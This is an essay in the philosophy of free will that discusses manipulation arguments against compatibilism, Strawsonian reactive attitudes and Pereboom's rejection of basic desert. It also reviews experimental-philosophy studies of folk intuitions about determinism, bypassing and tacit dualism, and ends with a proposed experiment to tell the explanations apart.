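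Pereboom answers a similar point that Nahmias raised in a talk. Suppose that Plum needs exactly fifteen units of added selfishness to decide to kill, and that the neuroscientists' equipment cannot produce more, so they could not have compensated if he had been kinder. Pereboom still thinks that Plum is not responsible, because the neuroscientists correctly calculated that fifteen units would guarantee the killing. He recognises that some people's intuitions may waver about this case, and it does seem less obvious that Plum is merely the neuroscientists' instrument.

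Other cases have no manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm changed her values overnight. If Natalie is not responsible for the murder she then commits, the presence of a controlling agent cannot fully explain why manipulated people are not responsible. Xiaofei Liu draws the opposite conclusion from a case in which random signals from a machine that nobody controls shape Plum's character. Liu thinks that because no agent is involved, Plum is no different from an ordinary determined person and is responsible. De Marco replies that this depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly replace Plum's values, he differs from an ordinary person in the way Sally does.

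Compatibilists can combine these replies. Fischer, for example, excuses Plum in Case 1 but not in Case 2. Opponents may answer any soft-line reply by inventing a victim who meets the proposed condition. But as they make the victim more like an ordinary person, it becomes less obvious that he is not responsible. Stephen Kearns develops this point into a dilemma. If manipulation itself removes responsibility, ordinary determined people are different because nobody has manipulated them. If it does not, incompatibilists should be able to leave out the manipulation and describe determined agents who still seem not to be responsible.

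It is also unclear whether determinism is what excuses the victims. De Marco and Cyr adapt a case of Mele's in which Paru undergoes a change like Sally's, but in an indeterministic world. Until the last moment, she might kill one neighbour, kill his twin or fall unconscious. She kills the first. If she is no more responsible than Sally, libertarians have to explain why an undetermined choice was not free. This is less of a problem for Pereboom, who thinks the indeterminism in most libertarian theories would not make us responsible either.

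### Which feature of manipulation matters

Arguments of this kind rely on people's reactions to manipulation, so it matters what causes those reactions. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested this in seven online experiments with 480 participants each. Each participant read one version of one of six stories, in which an initial cause leads a person, animal or thing to bring about a death. In one story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a cup of coffee. The drug makes a businessman want to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks over a table, killing a man called Cedric. In a contrasting version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric to avoid being scalded.

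Participants rated how far the first and second causes were morally responsible, acted with free will, deserved blame and caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo averaged these ratings into one score from 1 to 7. Experiment 1 compared full manipulation with the influence of an animal, object or robot, and the other experiments added features of manipulation one at a time. The table gives the second person's average score when the first cause had the feature and when it did not.

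| Experiment | Feature of the first cause | With | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full manipulation | 3.52 | 5.74 |
| 2 | Being human | 2.75 | 2.77 |
| 3 | Acting intentionally | 3.63 | 3.96 |
| 4 | Foreseeing the second person's action | 4.20 | 3.92 |
| 5 | Intending the second person's action | 5.47 | 5.83 |
| 6 | Intending the death as well | 4.87 | 5.44 |
| 7 | Bypassing the second person's normal reasoning | 3.63 | 5.42 |

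The scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the second person's intentions also varied. In Experiment 2, for example, he acted by accident, but in Experiments 1, 5, 6 and 7 he meant to kill. The features in Experiments 2, 3 and 4 had no significant effect on his score. His score fell slightly when the first person intended his action or intended the death. Bypassing his normal reasoning lowered it far more, and when he meant to kill, only versions with bypassing brought the average below the midpoint of 4.

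Participants in the experiments also judged the first agent less responsible if the second one intended the death too, although the second could not have influenced the first. So part of the apparent effect of manipulation may just be people dividing responsibility between two wrongdoers. The first cause affected the second agent's score significantly more than the reverse only in the two experiments that involved bypassing.

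Murray and Lombrozo conclude that the two premises of manipulation arguments conflict. Most people excuse a manipulated agent only if the manipulation involves bypassing. Determinism does not involve bypassing, so it differs in a relevant way from the manipulation that leads them to excuse the agent. Murray and Lombrozo also cite a 2013 study by Adam Feltz, which used Pereboom's four cases and found that participants rated Plum below the midpoint only when neuroscientists manipulated him directly.

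These experiments are good evidence for the soft line about Case 1 and against the claim that most people see no difference between the cases. They are weaker evidence about whether the difference should matter. Pereboom can say that people blame Plum in Case 4 because they overlook the causes of his decision, which his argument is meant to correct. The experiments also did not test Mele's story of Diana and Ernie, which involves no bypassing but still makes many philosophers hesitate to blame Ernie.

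### Whether blame has to wait for an answer

Galen Strawson's father, P. F. Strawson, thought that both sides were looking in the wrong place for what justifies blame. In "Freedom and Resentment", he starts from what he calls reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which respond to the good or ill will that people show one another. If someone steps on Anna's hand, she will resent it less if it was an accident. If the person who did it is a small child or severely deranged, she may stop resenting him and think about how to manage or treat him. Determinism would not make every injury an accident or every adult a child, so it gives us neither of these reasons to give up resentment.

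He also thought that we could not give up these attitudes entirely, and that a theory about causes would not make it rational to do so. They are part of friendship, love and the rest of life with other people. On this view, the owner can be grateful to Anna without first tracing the origins of her honesty.

P. F. Strawson was right that determinism is not an ordinary excuse. But no ordinary excuse seems to apply to Plum in the manipulation arguments. He does not kill by accident, and he is neither a child nor deranged, yet many people think it would be unfair to blame him. We cannot stop resenting people, but that does not show that they deserve it. Galen Strawson agrees with his father that no argument will make us stop seeing one another as responsible, but he still thinks the belief in ultimate responsibility is false.

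### What remains without desert

Pereboom denies that we have the kind of responsibility that involves *basic desert*. As Gregg Caruso explains in his *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, someone deserves blame in this sense just because she did wrong and understood that it was wrong, not because blaming her would do any good or because people have agreed to a practice of blame. Pereboom thinks we would have this responsibility only if we could, as agents, cause our decisions without anything determining us to do so. He finds that idea coherent but inconsistent with our best physical theories.

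Pereboom does not deny that people act for reasons or deliberate rationally. If Anna had kept the wallet, he could still tell her that she had done wrong and urge her to return it. He would justify this protest by what it could achieve, namely her moral development, the protection of others and reconciliation with the owner. Society could also justify restraining dangerous criminals by the right of self-defence. But he thinks resentment and indignation would be unjustified, because they presuppose that the wrongdoer deserves them.

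Giving up alternatives also creates a problem for moral obligation. Pereboom accepts that "ought" implies "can", and he thinks that determinism threatens obligation if it leaves nobody able to do otherwise. In that case, he would not say that Anna ought to have returned the wallet. He could still recommend that she return wallets in future, and he could call keeping this one wrong, because he defines wrongness by whether protest is justified. In friendship, he replaces obligations with commitments that friends resolve to honour. Such a morality might work well enough in practice, but compatibilists who think that Anna was able to do otherwise do not need to replace obligation.

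How much Pereboom and compatibilists still disagree depends on how the compatibilists justify blame. Dennett treats responsibility as a status that societies maintain because it is useful, so his disagreement with Pereboom is mostly about which practices work best and whether to call them "desert". Compatibilists who believe in basic desert disagree with Pereboom more deeply. They think that if Anna had knowingly kept the wallet, she would have deserved blame even if blaming her did no one any good.

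## What surveys and experiments show about the source of the intuitions

The dualism diagnosis includes the psychological claim that people find determinism threatening because they tacitly picture the self as separate from the physical process. Experimental philosophers, who put philosophical questions to members of the public and compare the answers, have studied this feeling of threat since the early 2000s, but they have done much less to find out whether dualism causes it.

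### Universe A

Kane has written that most ordinary people start out as "natural incompatibilists". Eddy Nahmias and three colleagues tested this in 2005 and 2006 with students who had never studied free will. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024) describes their main scenario. In 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, a supercomputer deduces from all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world that he will rob a bank at six in the evening on 26 January 2195, and he does. Most students thought the scenario was impossible, so the researchers asked them to suppose that it happened anyway. Of those who read about the robbery, 83 per cent judged Jeremy blameworthy. In a version where he saves a child instead, 88 per cent judged him praiseworthy.

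Because people might think a computer could predict an undetermined action, the researchers also wrote a story about identical twins whose genes and upbringing completely cause their values. A selfish family adopts Fred and a kind one adopts Barney. Among participants, 60 per cent blamed Fred for doing something wrong and 64 per cent praised Barney for doing something right.

Nichols and Knobe (2007) got a very different result in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* by asking a more general question. Undergraduates at the University of Utah read about two universes. In Universe A, "everything that happens is completely caused by whatever happened before it". John's decision to have French fries there, for example, had to happen, given everything that came before it. In Universe B, the past completely causes everything except human decisions. Over 90 per cent of the students thought that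 our own universe is more like B.

One group then had to say whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. Another group read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside to be with his secretary. In this group, 72 per cent said Bill was fully morally responsible. The two answers conflict, because if nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, Bill cannot be.

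Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill distorted people's judgment. In another experiment, 64 per cent thought a rapist in Universe A could be fully responsible, but only 23 per cent thought a tax cheat could. Later work suggests that emotion is a small part of the explanation. Inarimori and colleagues report that patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotion still gave compatibilist answers about concrete cases, and that emotion had a small effect across thirty studies.

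The gap between abstract and concrete answers is robust. When researchers put the abstract question to people in four places, the share giving the incompatibilist answer ranged from 63 per cent in Hong Kong to 75 per cent in the United States. In a study of twenty countries, people mostly gave compatibilist answers about a concrete case. The dualism diagnosis therefore has an intuition to explain, but one that appears mainly when people think about determinism in general terms. The diagnosis also has to explain why a tacit picture of the self would affect people's answers about everyone in Universe A so much more than their answers about Bill.

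### Misreading determinism as bypassing

Nahmias and Dylan Murray proposed that most of the incompatibilist answers come from mistakenly taking determinism to imply bypassing, which means that what someone thinks, wants and decides makes no difference to what she does. This is the fatalist inference from the example of Anna's wallet, and a questionnaire can measure whether people make it.

Their participants read one of four deterministic scenarios. Some were about Universe A, and others were about a universe that someone re-creates again and again from the same starting point, with everyone making the same decisions each time. Participants used a six-point scale to rate whether people there could have free will, be morally responsible and deserve blame. They also rated four bypassing statements, such as that "a person's decisions have no effect on what they end up doing". The more they agreed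 with these statements, the less free will and responsibility they attributed, with a correlation of −0.73.

If the misunderstanding produces the incompatibilist answers, those answers don't support incompatibilism, because compatibilists also deny that people are responsible for actions on which their decisions have no effect. Most people seem to share that judgment. In work that Inarimori and colleagues describe, Adam Feltz and Melissa Millan told participants that God's foreknowledge made it impossible for a man not to kill his wife, and on average participants still attributed free will to him. But when James Andow and Florian Cova explicitly added that the man's mental states played no causal role, most participants did not attribute free will to him. The experiments on manipulation provide similar evidence, since bypassing lowered judgments of responsibility far more than anything else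 did.

### Which judgment comes first

The correlation does not show that people deny free will *because* they think determinism involves bypassing. Murray and Nahmias argued for this with a statistical method called mediation analysis. Let X be the scenario a participant read, M her average agreement with the bypassing statements, and Y her average rating of free will and responsibility. The researchers first check that X predicts Y, that X predicts M, and that M predicts Y. Then they predict Y from X and M together:

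Y = c′X + bM + error

If c′ is close to zero, knowing which scenario someone read barely helps predict her judgment about free will once we know her bypassing score. Murray and Nahmias found this pattern when they compared the two abstract scenarios, and concluded that the scenario affects judgments about free will by affecting judgments about bypassing.

Rose and Nichols explain in *The Lesson of Bypassing* why this conclusion does not follow. The researchers assigned the scenarios, so participants' answers cannot have caused X. But the researchers only measured M and Y. The equation summarises correlations, which don't show whether M causes Y or Y causes M, and putting Y on the left assumes the former without testing it. When two scores are as closely related as these, one can often swap them and find that Y accounts for the effect of X on M just as well. Murray and Nahmias later swapped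 them in an analysis of their own data and found that the reversed model also fit.

Rose and Nichols then ran a new study, with a final sample of 60 people recruited online. All of them read about Universes A and B, and the researchers varied which universe the questions were about. They compared two complete causal models:

- **Bypassing first:** universe → bypassing → free will and responsibility
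- **Free will first:** universe → free will and responsibility → bypassing

If bypassing comes first, the universe people were asked about should not affect free will ratings among those with the same bypassing score. If free will comes first, it should not affect bypassing ratings among those with the same free will score. The data fitted the free-will-first model well (p = 0.34, where a low value would mean a poor fit) and the bypassing-first model badly (p = 0.001). Rose and Nichols concluded that people first judge that determinism excludes free will, and only then agree that decisions have no effect.

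This is better evidence than a single mediation analysis, but it still assumes that the questions measure the two judgments equally well. If the bypassing statements are a rougher measure, people with the same bypassing score may differ in their actual beliefs about bypassing, and the universe will still predict their free will ratings even if the bypassing judgment comes first. In a related simulation by Cova, adding noise to the bypassing scores made them seem to explain less than they did. The evidence also assumes that no third judgment causes both. Someone who thinks that nobody in Universe A truly decides anything might, for that reason, deny free will and agree that decisions have no effect.

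A more direct test is to change one judgment and see whether the other changes. Murray and Nahmias did this by adding a statement to their scenarios that determinism does not involve bypassing. Bypassing scores in the abstract cases fell, and ratings of free will and responsibility rose, which counts against the free-will-first model. Rose and Nichols reply that for Universe A, the share of people making bypassing judgments fell only from 66 to 49 per cent. Also, telling participants that decisions have effects in Universe A tells them that people there make decisions, and this may be what changed their minds.

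### Whether anyone decides in Universe A

Rose and Nichols had evidence that this matters. In another experiment, 95 people read about a deterministic universe and answered questions about decisions, mental arithmetic or trees falling in an earthquake. They rated how much they agreed that the apparent cause has no effect, for example that the earth's shaking makes no difference to whether trees fall. They also said whether people in that universe make decisions or add numbers, or whether trees there fall.

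| | Decisions | Arithmetic | Falling trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement that the cause has no effect (1 to 7) | 4.75 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| Share who said that such things do not happen there | 47% | 12% | 0% |

Nearly half of those asked about decisions said that people in a deterministic universe don't make any. Someone who believes this can agree that decisions have no effect there without thinking that people make decisions which are then bypassed. Rose and Nichols compare this to saying that random processes have no effect on behaviour in a deterministic universe, which is true because such a universe has no random processes.

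Their next experiment makes the result look less dramatic. Its 103 participants read about a man in a deterministic universe who looks at a menu and orders French fries, and rated the claim that he made a decision before he ordered. Those who saw this question first gave an average rating of 3.94 on a scale from 1 to 6, slightly on the side of agreement. A similar claim, that a man had added up some prices before he stated the total, averaged 4.77. So participants doubted the decision more than the addition, but many still accepted that a man in a deterministic universe decides what to eat.

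If Rose and Nichols are right about the causal order, the incompatibilist answers do not come from a simple misreading of the scenario. That would not refute the dualism diagnosis, because its defenders could say that people deny that there are decisions in Universe A because they think a self makes decisions from outside the chain of causes. But people might also think, as Kane and Steward do, that a decision requires more than one possible outcome, and they could think this without having any view about what the self is made of.

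### An objection to the wording

The bypassing statements can be read in more than one way. As Björnsson quotes them in *Incompatibilism and "Bypassed" Agency*, they are claims that someone's decisions, wants or beliefs do not affect what she will "end up being caused to do". He objects that an incompatibilist could agree with such a statement without being mistaken. The phrase suggests that something else is already causing what she does. A participant might accept that Anna's decision is one of the steps that lead to the wallet's return, and still agree with the statement because earlier events had already settled everything her decision contributes.

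Björnsson explains the gap between abstract and concrete cases differently. He thinks we hold someone responsible for an event when we see her motives as an important part of the explanation. Which causes seem important depends on our interests. After a house burns down, most people will blame the lightning, while a fire engineer may point to the missing lightning rod. A description of Universe A draws attention to a chain of causes that goes back to the beginning of the universe, in which Bill's motives are only one link. The story of the murder draws attention back to his motives, so he seems responsible.

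This explanation does not require that people tacitly believe in a soul or misunderstand determinism, and it accounts for the main finding that the dualism diagnosis leaves puzzling. Björnsson repeated the experiment with 155 people. On a six-point scale, their average agreement that someone could be responsible was 2.37 in the abstract case and 3.58 in the concrete case, but individual answers varied widely. The explanation also fits this variation, since people who shared a simple rule about responsibility would probably have given more similar answers.

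### Volcanoes, computers and ice cream

The best evidence for the dualism diagnosis is that people treat human action as a special case when they reason about determinism. Rose and Nichols report that people who have had determinism explained to them still say that whether a volcano erupts depends on the physical processes that precede the eruption. When Joshua Knobe described a deterministic universe that contained computers, people tended to reject the claim that a computer's data and programs have no effect on what it does. A general confusion between determinism and fatalism would have affected people's judgments about volcanoes and computers too. Instead, people seem to think that determinism disrupts human agency but leaves machines working normally.

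One would expect that result if they thought of a computer as part of the physical process and of a person as outside it. But when Knobe asked about facial expressions, people tended to reject the claim that emotions have no effect on those expressions in a deterministic universe. Emotions are as much a part of the mind as decisions are, so if people exempted the whole mind from physical causes, as Descartes's picture suggests, they should also have expected determinism to disrupt the link between fear and a frightened face.

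Knobe's work with Adam Bear suggests that people distinguish what someone does actively from what she undergoes passively. *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (Knobe 2025) gives the example of someone in a deterministic universe who craves ice cream. People think that she could give in and buy some, but not that she could resist and go without. In both cases, her behaviour follows from what is going on in her mind.

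These answers suggest that people imagine a self that is distinct from its cravings and can overrule them, which is the kind of self Hobart rejected. This partly supports the dualism diagnosis, because Dennett and Yudkowsky also object to picturing the self as something separate from its desires. But such a self need not be immaterial, since someone might think of self-control as a physical ability that works only if nothing determines the outcome in advance.

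### Importing chance into a deterministic world

The compatibilist answers may also rest on a misunderstanding. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues gave 1,296 people in the United States versions of the supercomputer and re-created universe scenarios, some about a human being and others about a robot. Everyone in this sample had correctly agreed that the scenario was deterministic. They then rated, on a slider from 0 to 100, how likely the agent was to do something different from what the scenario laid down. The right answer is zero, but half of those who read about a particular action chose a higher number, as did 64 per cent of those who read an abstract version.

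People who read chance into the scenario in this way were much more likely to attribute free will. In the abstract cases, including those about robots, 45 per cent of them did so, compared with 13 per cent of those who answered zero. Among people who answered zero about a human agent, only 39 per cent said the agent was free. Nadelhoffer and colleagues conclude that many people who look like compatibilists have tacitly made the scenario indeterministic.

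The test is rather strict, since it counts even a 1 on the slider as a mistake. A participant might choose a low number because she doubts that any computer could be infallible, not because she believes Jeremy's decision is undetermined. Nadelhoffer and colleagues found more of these errors with the supercomputer than with the re-created universe, where nobody makes a prediction. But doubts about computers don't explain why people read more chance into the story when the agent was human than when it was a robot.

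Tacit dualism could explain that difference, if people imagine that Jeremy has a soul and the robot does not. But this belief would then make people *less* worried about determinism, because they would assume that Jeremy escapes it. Tacit dualism would therefore explain both the answer that determinism excludes free will and the answer that it doesn't, so it needs independent evidence. Nadelhoffer and colleagues also mention John Turri's suggestion, which requires no soul, that people may see human actions as part of the natural world, with ordinary causes, but think that humans can resist those causes in a way that objects cannot.

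### Do people have a view of determinism?

In a later study by Inarimori and colleagues, almost everyone seemed to misunderstand Universe A. All the participants had passed a simple check by agreeing that everything there is completely caused by what happened before. They then rated four statements that each contained a mistake about determinism. Of those who saw statements that imported chance, 67 per cent agreed with at least one, compared with 98 per cent for bypassing and 95 per cent for fatalism. Agreeing with one statement out of four counted as a misunderstanding, so these figures probably overstate how confused people are. But the researchers had worded the bypassing statements to avoid Björnsson's objection, so the wording of the earlier statements cannot be the whole explanation.

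In May 2025, Knobe argued on the Experimental Philosophy Blog that researchers should stop treating such answers as the results of flawed study design. If some people in a survey said that abortion sends the soul of the fetus to hell, he reasons, we might think they were badly wrong, but we would have learned what they believe. Similarly, people who say that beliefs and values make no difference in Universe A may be revealing an extreme form of incompatibilism, according to which determinism would destroy ordinary agency.

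Samuel Murray, who has worked with Nadelhoffer on these misunderstandings, replied that people's answers are not just extreme but inconsistent. In one of their studies, a fair number of participants agreed with all of the following claims about a person in a deterministic scenario:

- It makes no sense to say that he made his own choice.
- He will perform the action no matter what.
- There was at least a slight chance that he could have chosen not to, even if everything beforehand had been exactly the same.

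It is hard to see how someone could be bound to act no matter what and also have had a chance of choosing not to. Murray concluded that people who have not studied philosophy have no concept of determinism, and so have neither a compatibilist nor an incompatibilist view of it. He compared determinism to nuclear fission, for which there may be no everyday concept, and contrasted it with love and happiness, for which there clearly is one.

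Knobe accepted that the answers conflict, but he thinks this is because ordinary people have both compatibilist and incompatibilist intuitions, just as philosophers do. In his view, philosophers differ mainly in being bothered by the conflict. Murray granted that inconsistent answers alone do not show that people lack a concept. Neither could say what evidence would settle the matter.

Murray's view seems right about the word "determinism" and the precise thesis it names, which most people have never had to consider. But people do have a concept of a decision, and they bring it to any story about Universe A. This could explain why they reliably treat decisions differently from sums, and human beings differently from computers, even though their answers do not form a consistent theory. If so, the question is why people think of decisions as they do, and tacit dualism is one possible answer.

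### Belief in souls and belief in free will

Few of these experiments measured belief in dualism, but Forstmann and Burgmer (2018) did so directly in *A free will needs a free mind*. In their first study, 364 people recruited online rated twelve statements about mind and body. Based on the answers, the statements fell into two groups. One expressed substance dualism, for example that each of us has a soul separate from the body, and the other expressed the view that the mind is nothing more than brain activity. Participants also rated statements about determinism and about free will, such as "People always have the ability to do otherwise".

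People who believed more strongly in souls also tended to believe more strongly in free will, but the correlation was only 0.25, so dualism accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in belief in free will. In a second study, with 297 people, the correlation was 0.17, and dualism accounted for about 3 per cent. The belief that the mind is just the brain did not correlate significantly with belief in free will in either study.

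The second study also separated two beliefs that "determinism" can cover. People who believed in souls tended to believe in fate (a correlation of 0.48) but were slightly less inclined to believe that natural laws and biology determine what people do (−0.13). Those who thought that the mind is the brain showed roughly the opposite pattern. So people who agree on a questionnaire that everything "had to happen" may do so because they believe in destiny or because they believe that natural laws determine what happens.

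Wisniewski, Deutschländer and Haynes surveyed 900 people in the United States and 900 in Singapore for *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs* (2019). Each sample closely matched its country's adults under 65 in age and sex.

| | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Believed in free will | 82% | 85% |
| Believed in determinism | 31% | 59% |
| Believed in dualism | 76% | 88% |
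| Variation in free will belief that dualism accounted for | 10% | 26% |
| Variation in free will belief that determinism accounted for | 2% | 18% |

In both countries, belief in dualism predicted belief in free will better than belief in determinism did. Belief in determinism was almost twice as common in Singapore, but belief in free will was about equally strong in both countries. People who believed more in determinism also tended to believe slightly more in free will.

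Participants also rated the claim that if people turned out to have no immaterial souls, they would have no free will. In the United States 77 per cent agreed, and in Singapore 83 per cent. These figures may support the dualism diagnosis less strongly than they appear to, because 86 per cent of the Americans who accepted a compatibilist definition of free will also accepted an incompatibilist one. Wisniewski and colleagues found no general tendency to say yes in another questionnaire that the same people completed, but the overlap still suggests that agreement with a single statement is weak evidence of someone's settled view.

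Other studies, several of which Forstmann and Burgmer summarise, suggest that people do not rely on the idea of a soul when they consider actual cases. People whom Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle asked to explain free will talked about choosing what one wants without constraint and did not mention souls unprompted. Mele's participants still attributed free will to someone after reading a description that emphasised a physicalist view of the world, but not when they learned that a drug made him comply with orders. Nahmias and two colleagues found that people considered someone free and responsible even if brain data could predict his actions perfectly.

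The larger problem is that these surveys mostly measure the wrong belief. The dualism diagnosis is about why people think determinism would exclude free will, but Forstmann and Burgmer, and Wisniewski and colleagues, mainly examined who believes that we have free will. Someone can believe in souls and free will and still be a compatibilist, like a dualist who accepts Hume's definition of liberty. Harris believes in neither souls nor free will, yet he thinks determinism excludes free will. Dualism and belief in free will would correlate if believers in souls had a more exalted view of human beings, whatever they thought about determinism.

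Wisniewski and colleagues found that among the Americans who believed least in dualism, those who believed more in determinism believed less in free will. Among those who believed most in dualism, the relation was reversed. This is the opposite of what one would expect if a dualist picture of the self made determinism threatening, but dualists may have assumed that determinism applies only to bodies, or they may have been thinking of fate. In Singapore, belief in determinism went with more belief in free will among strong and weak dualists alike. So the most relevant evidence in the survey doesn't support or refute the diagnosis.

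Surveys of philosophers raise the same difficulty. Forstmann and Burgmer cite the PhilPapers survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers as finding that most contemporary philosophers are compatibilists. Libertarians may well reject physicalism more often than compatibilists do, since souls offer one way to escape physical determination. But libertarians believe in both free will and incompatibilism, so such a correlation would not show which of the two beliefs goes with dualism. It would be more useful to compare compatibilists with philosophers who deny free will because of determinism. If tacit dualism produces incompatibilism, those who deny free will should be more prone to tacit dualism than compatibilists are, even though many of them, like Harris, explicitly reject the soul.

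### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To test the dualism diagnosis, researchers need to vary whether the self is physical while keeping determinism the same. They could first teach participants what determinism means, and continue only with those who understand that decisions have effects in a deterministic universe and that there is no chance of a different outcome. Half would then read about a universe in which people are entirely physical and their brains follow strict laws, and half about one in which each person is an immaterial soul whose decisions follow from earlier events by equally strict laws. Both groups would say whether people in their universe could have free will and deserve blame.

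The explanations predict different results:

| What produces the incompatibilist answers | Law-governed brains | Law-governed souls |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading determinism as bypassing | Mostly disappear | Mostly disappear |
| Picturing the self as outside the physical process | Remain common | Become much rarer |
| Believing that decisions must be undetermined | Remain common | Remain common |
| Having no settled view of determinism | Change with the wording | Change with the wording |

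If the dualism diagnosis is right, people in the first group would feel that a brain was making the decisions instead of the person. Those in the second group would not have this worry, because they would see the soul making the decisions as the person. The difference should be largest among participants who lean most towards dualism. Researchers would have to measure dualist leanings separately, perhaps some weeks earlier and with questions that don't mention freedom.

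If law-governed souls seemed as unfree as law-governed brains, someone who thinks the conflict assumes Cartesian dualism could still say that people imagine a further self, distinct from the soul. But Descartes held that the soul is the self, so this would no longer be his view, and the objection to it would have nothing to do with physics.

The training could itself bias the results. Rose and Nichols excluded 63 of the 158 people they recruited for their experiment on decisions and arithmetic for failing one or both of two simple questions about the scenario. A harder test would exclude more, and those who remained might reason more like philosophy students than like the general public. The lessons might also teach participants an answer along with the concept. Researchers could check for this by using two differently worded courses and questioning everyone again a few months later. If the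 answers depended on the course or changed over time, that would support Samuel Murray's view that there was no settled intuition to explain. Knobe's view would gain support if people who understood determinism still gave conflicting answers about abstract and concrete cases.
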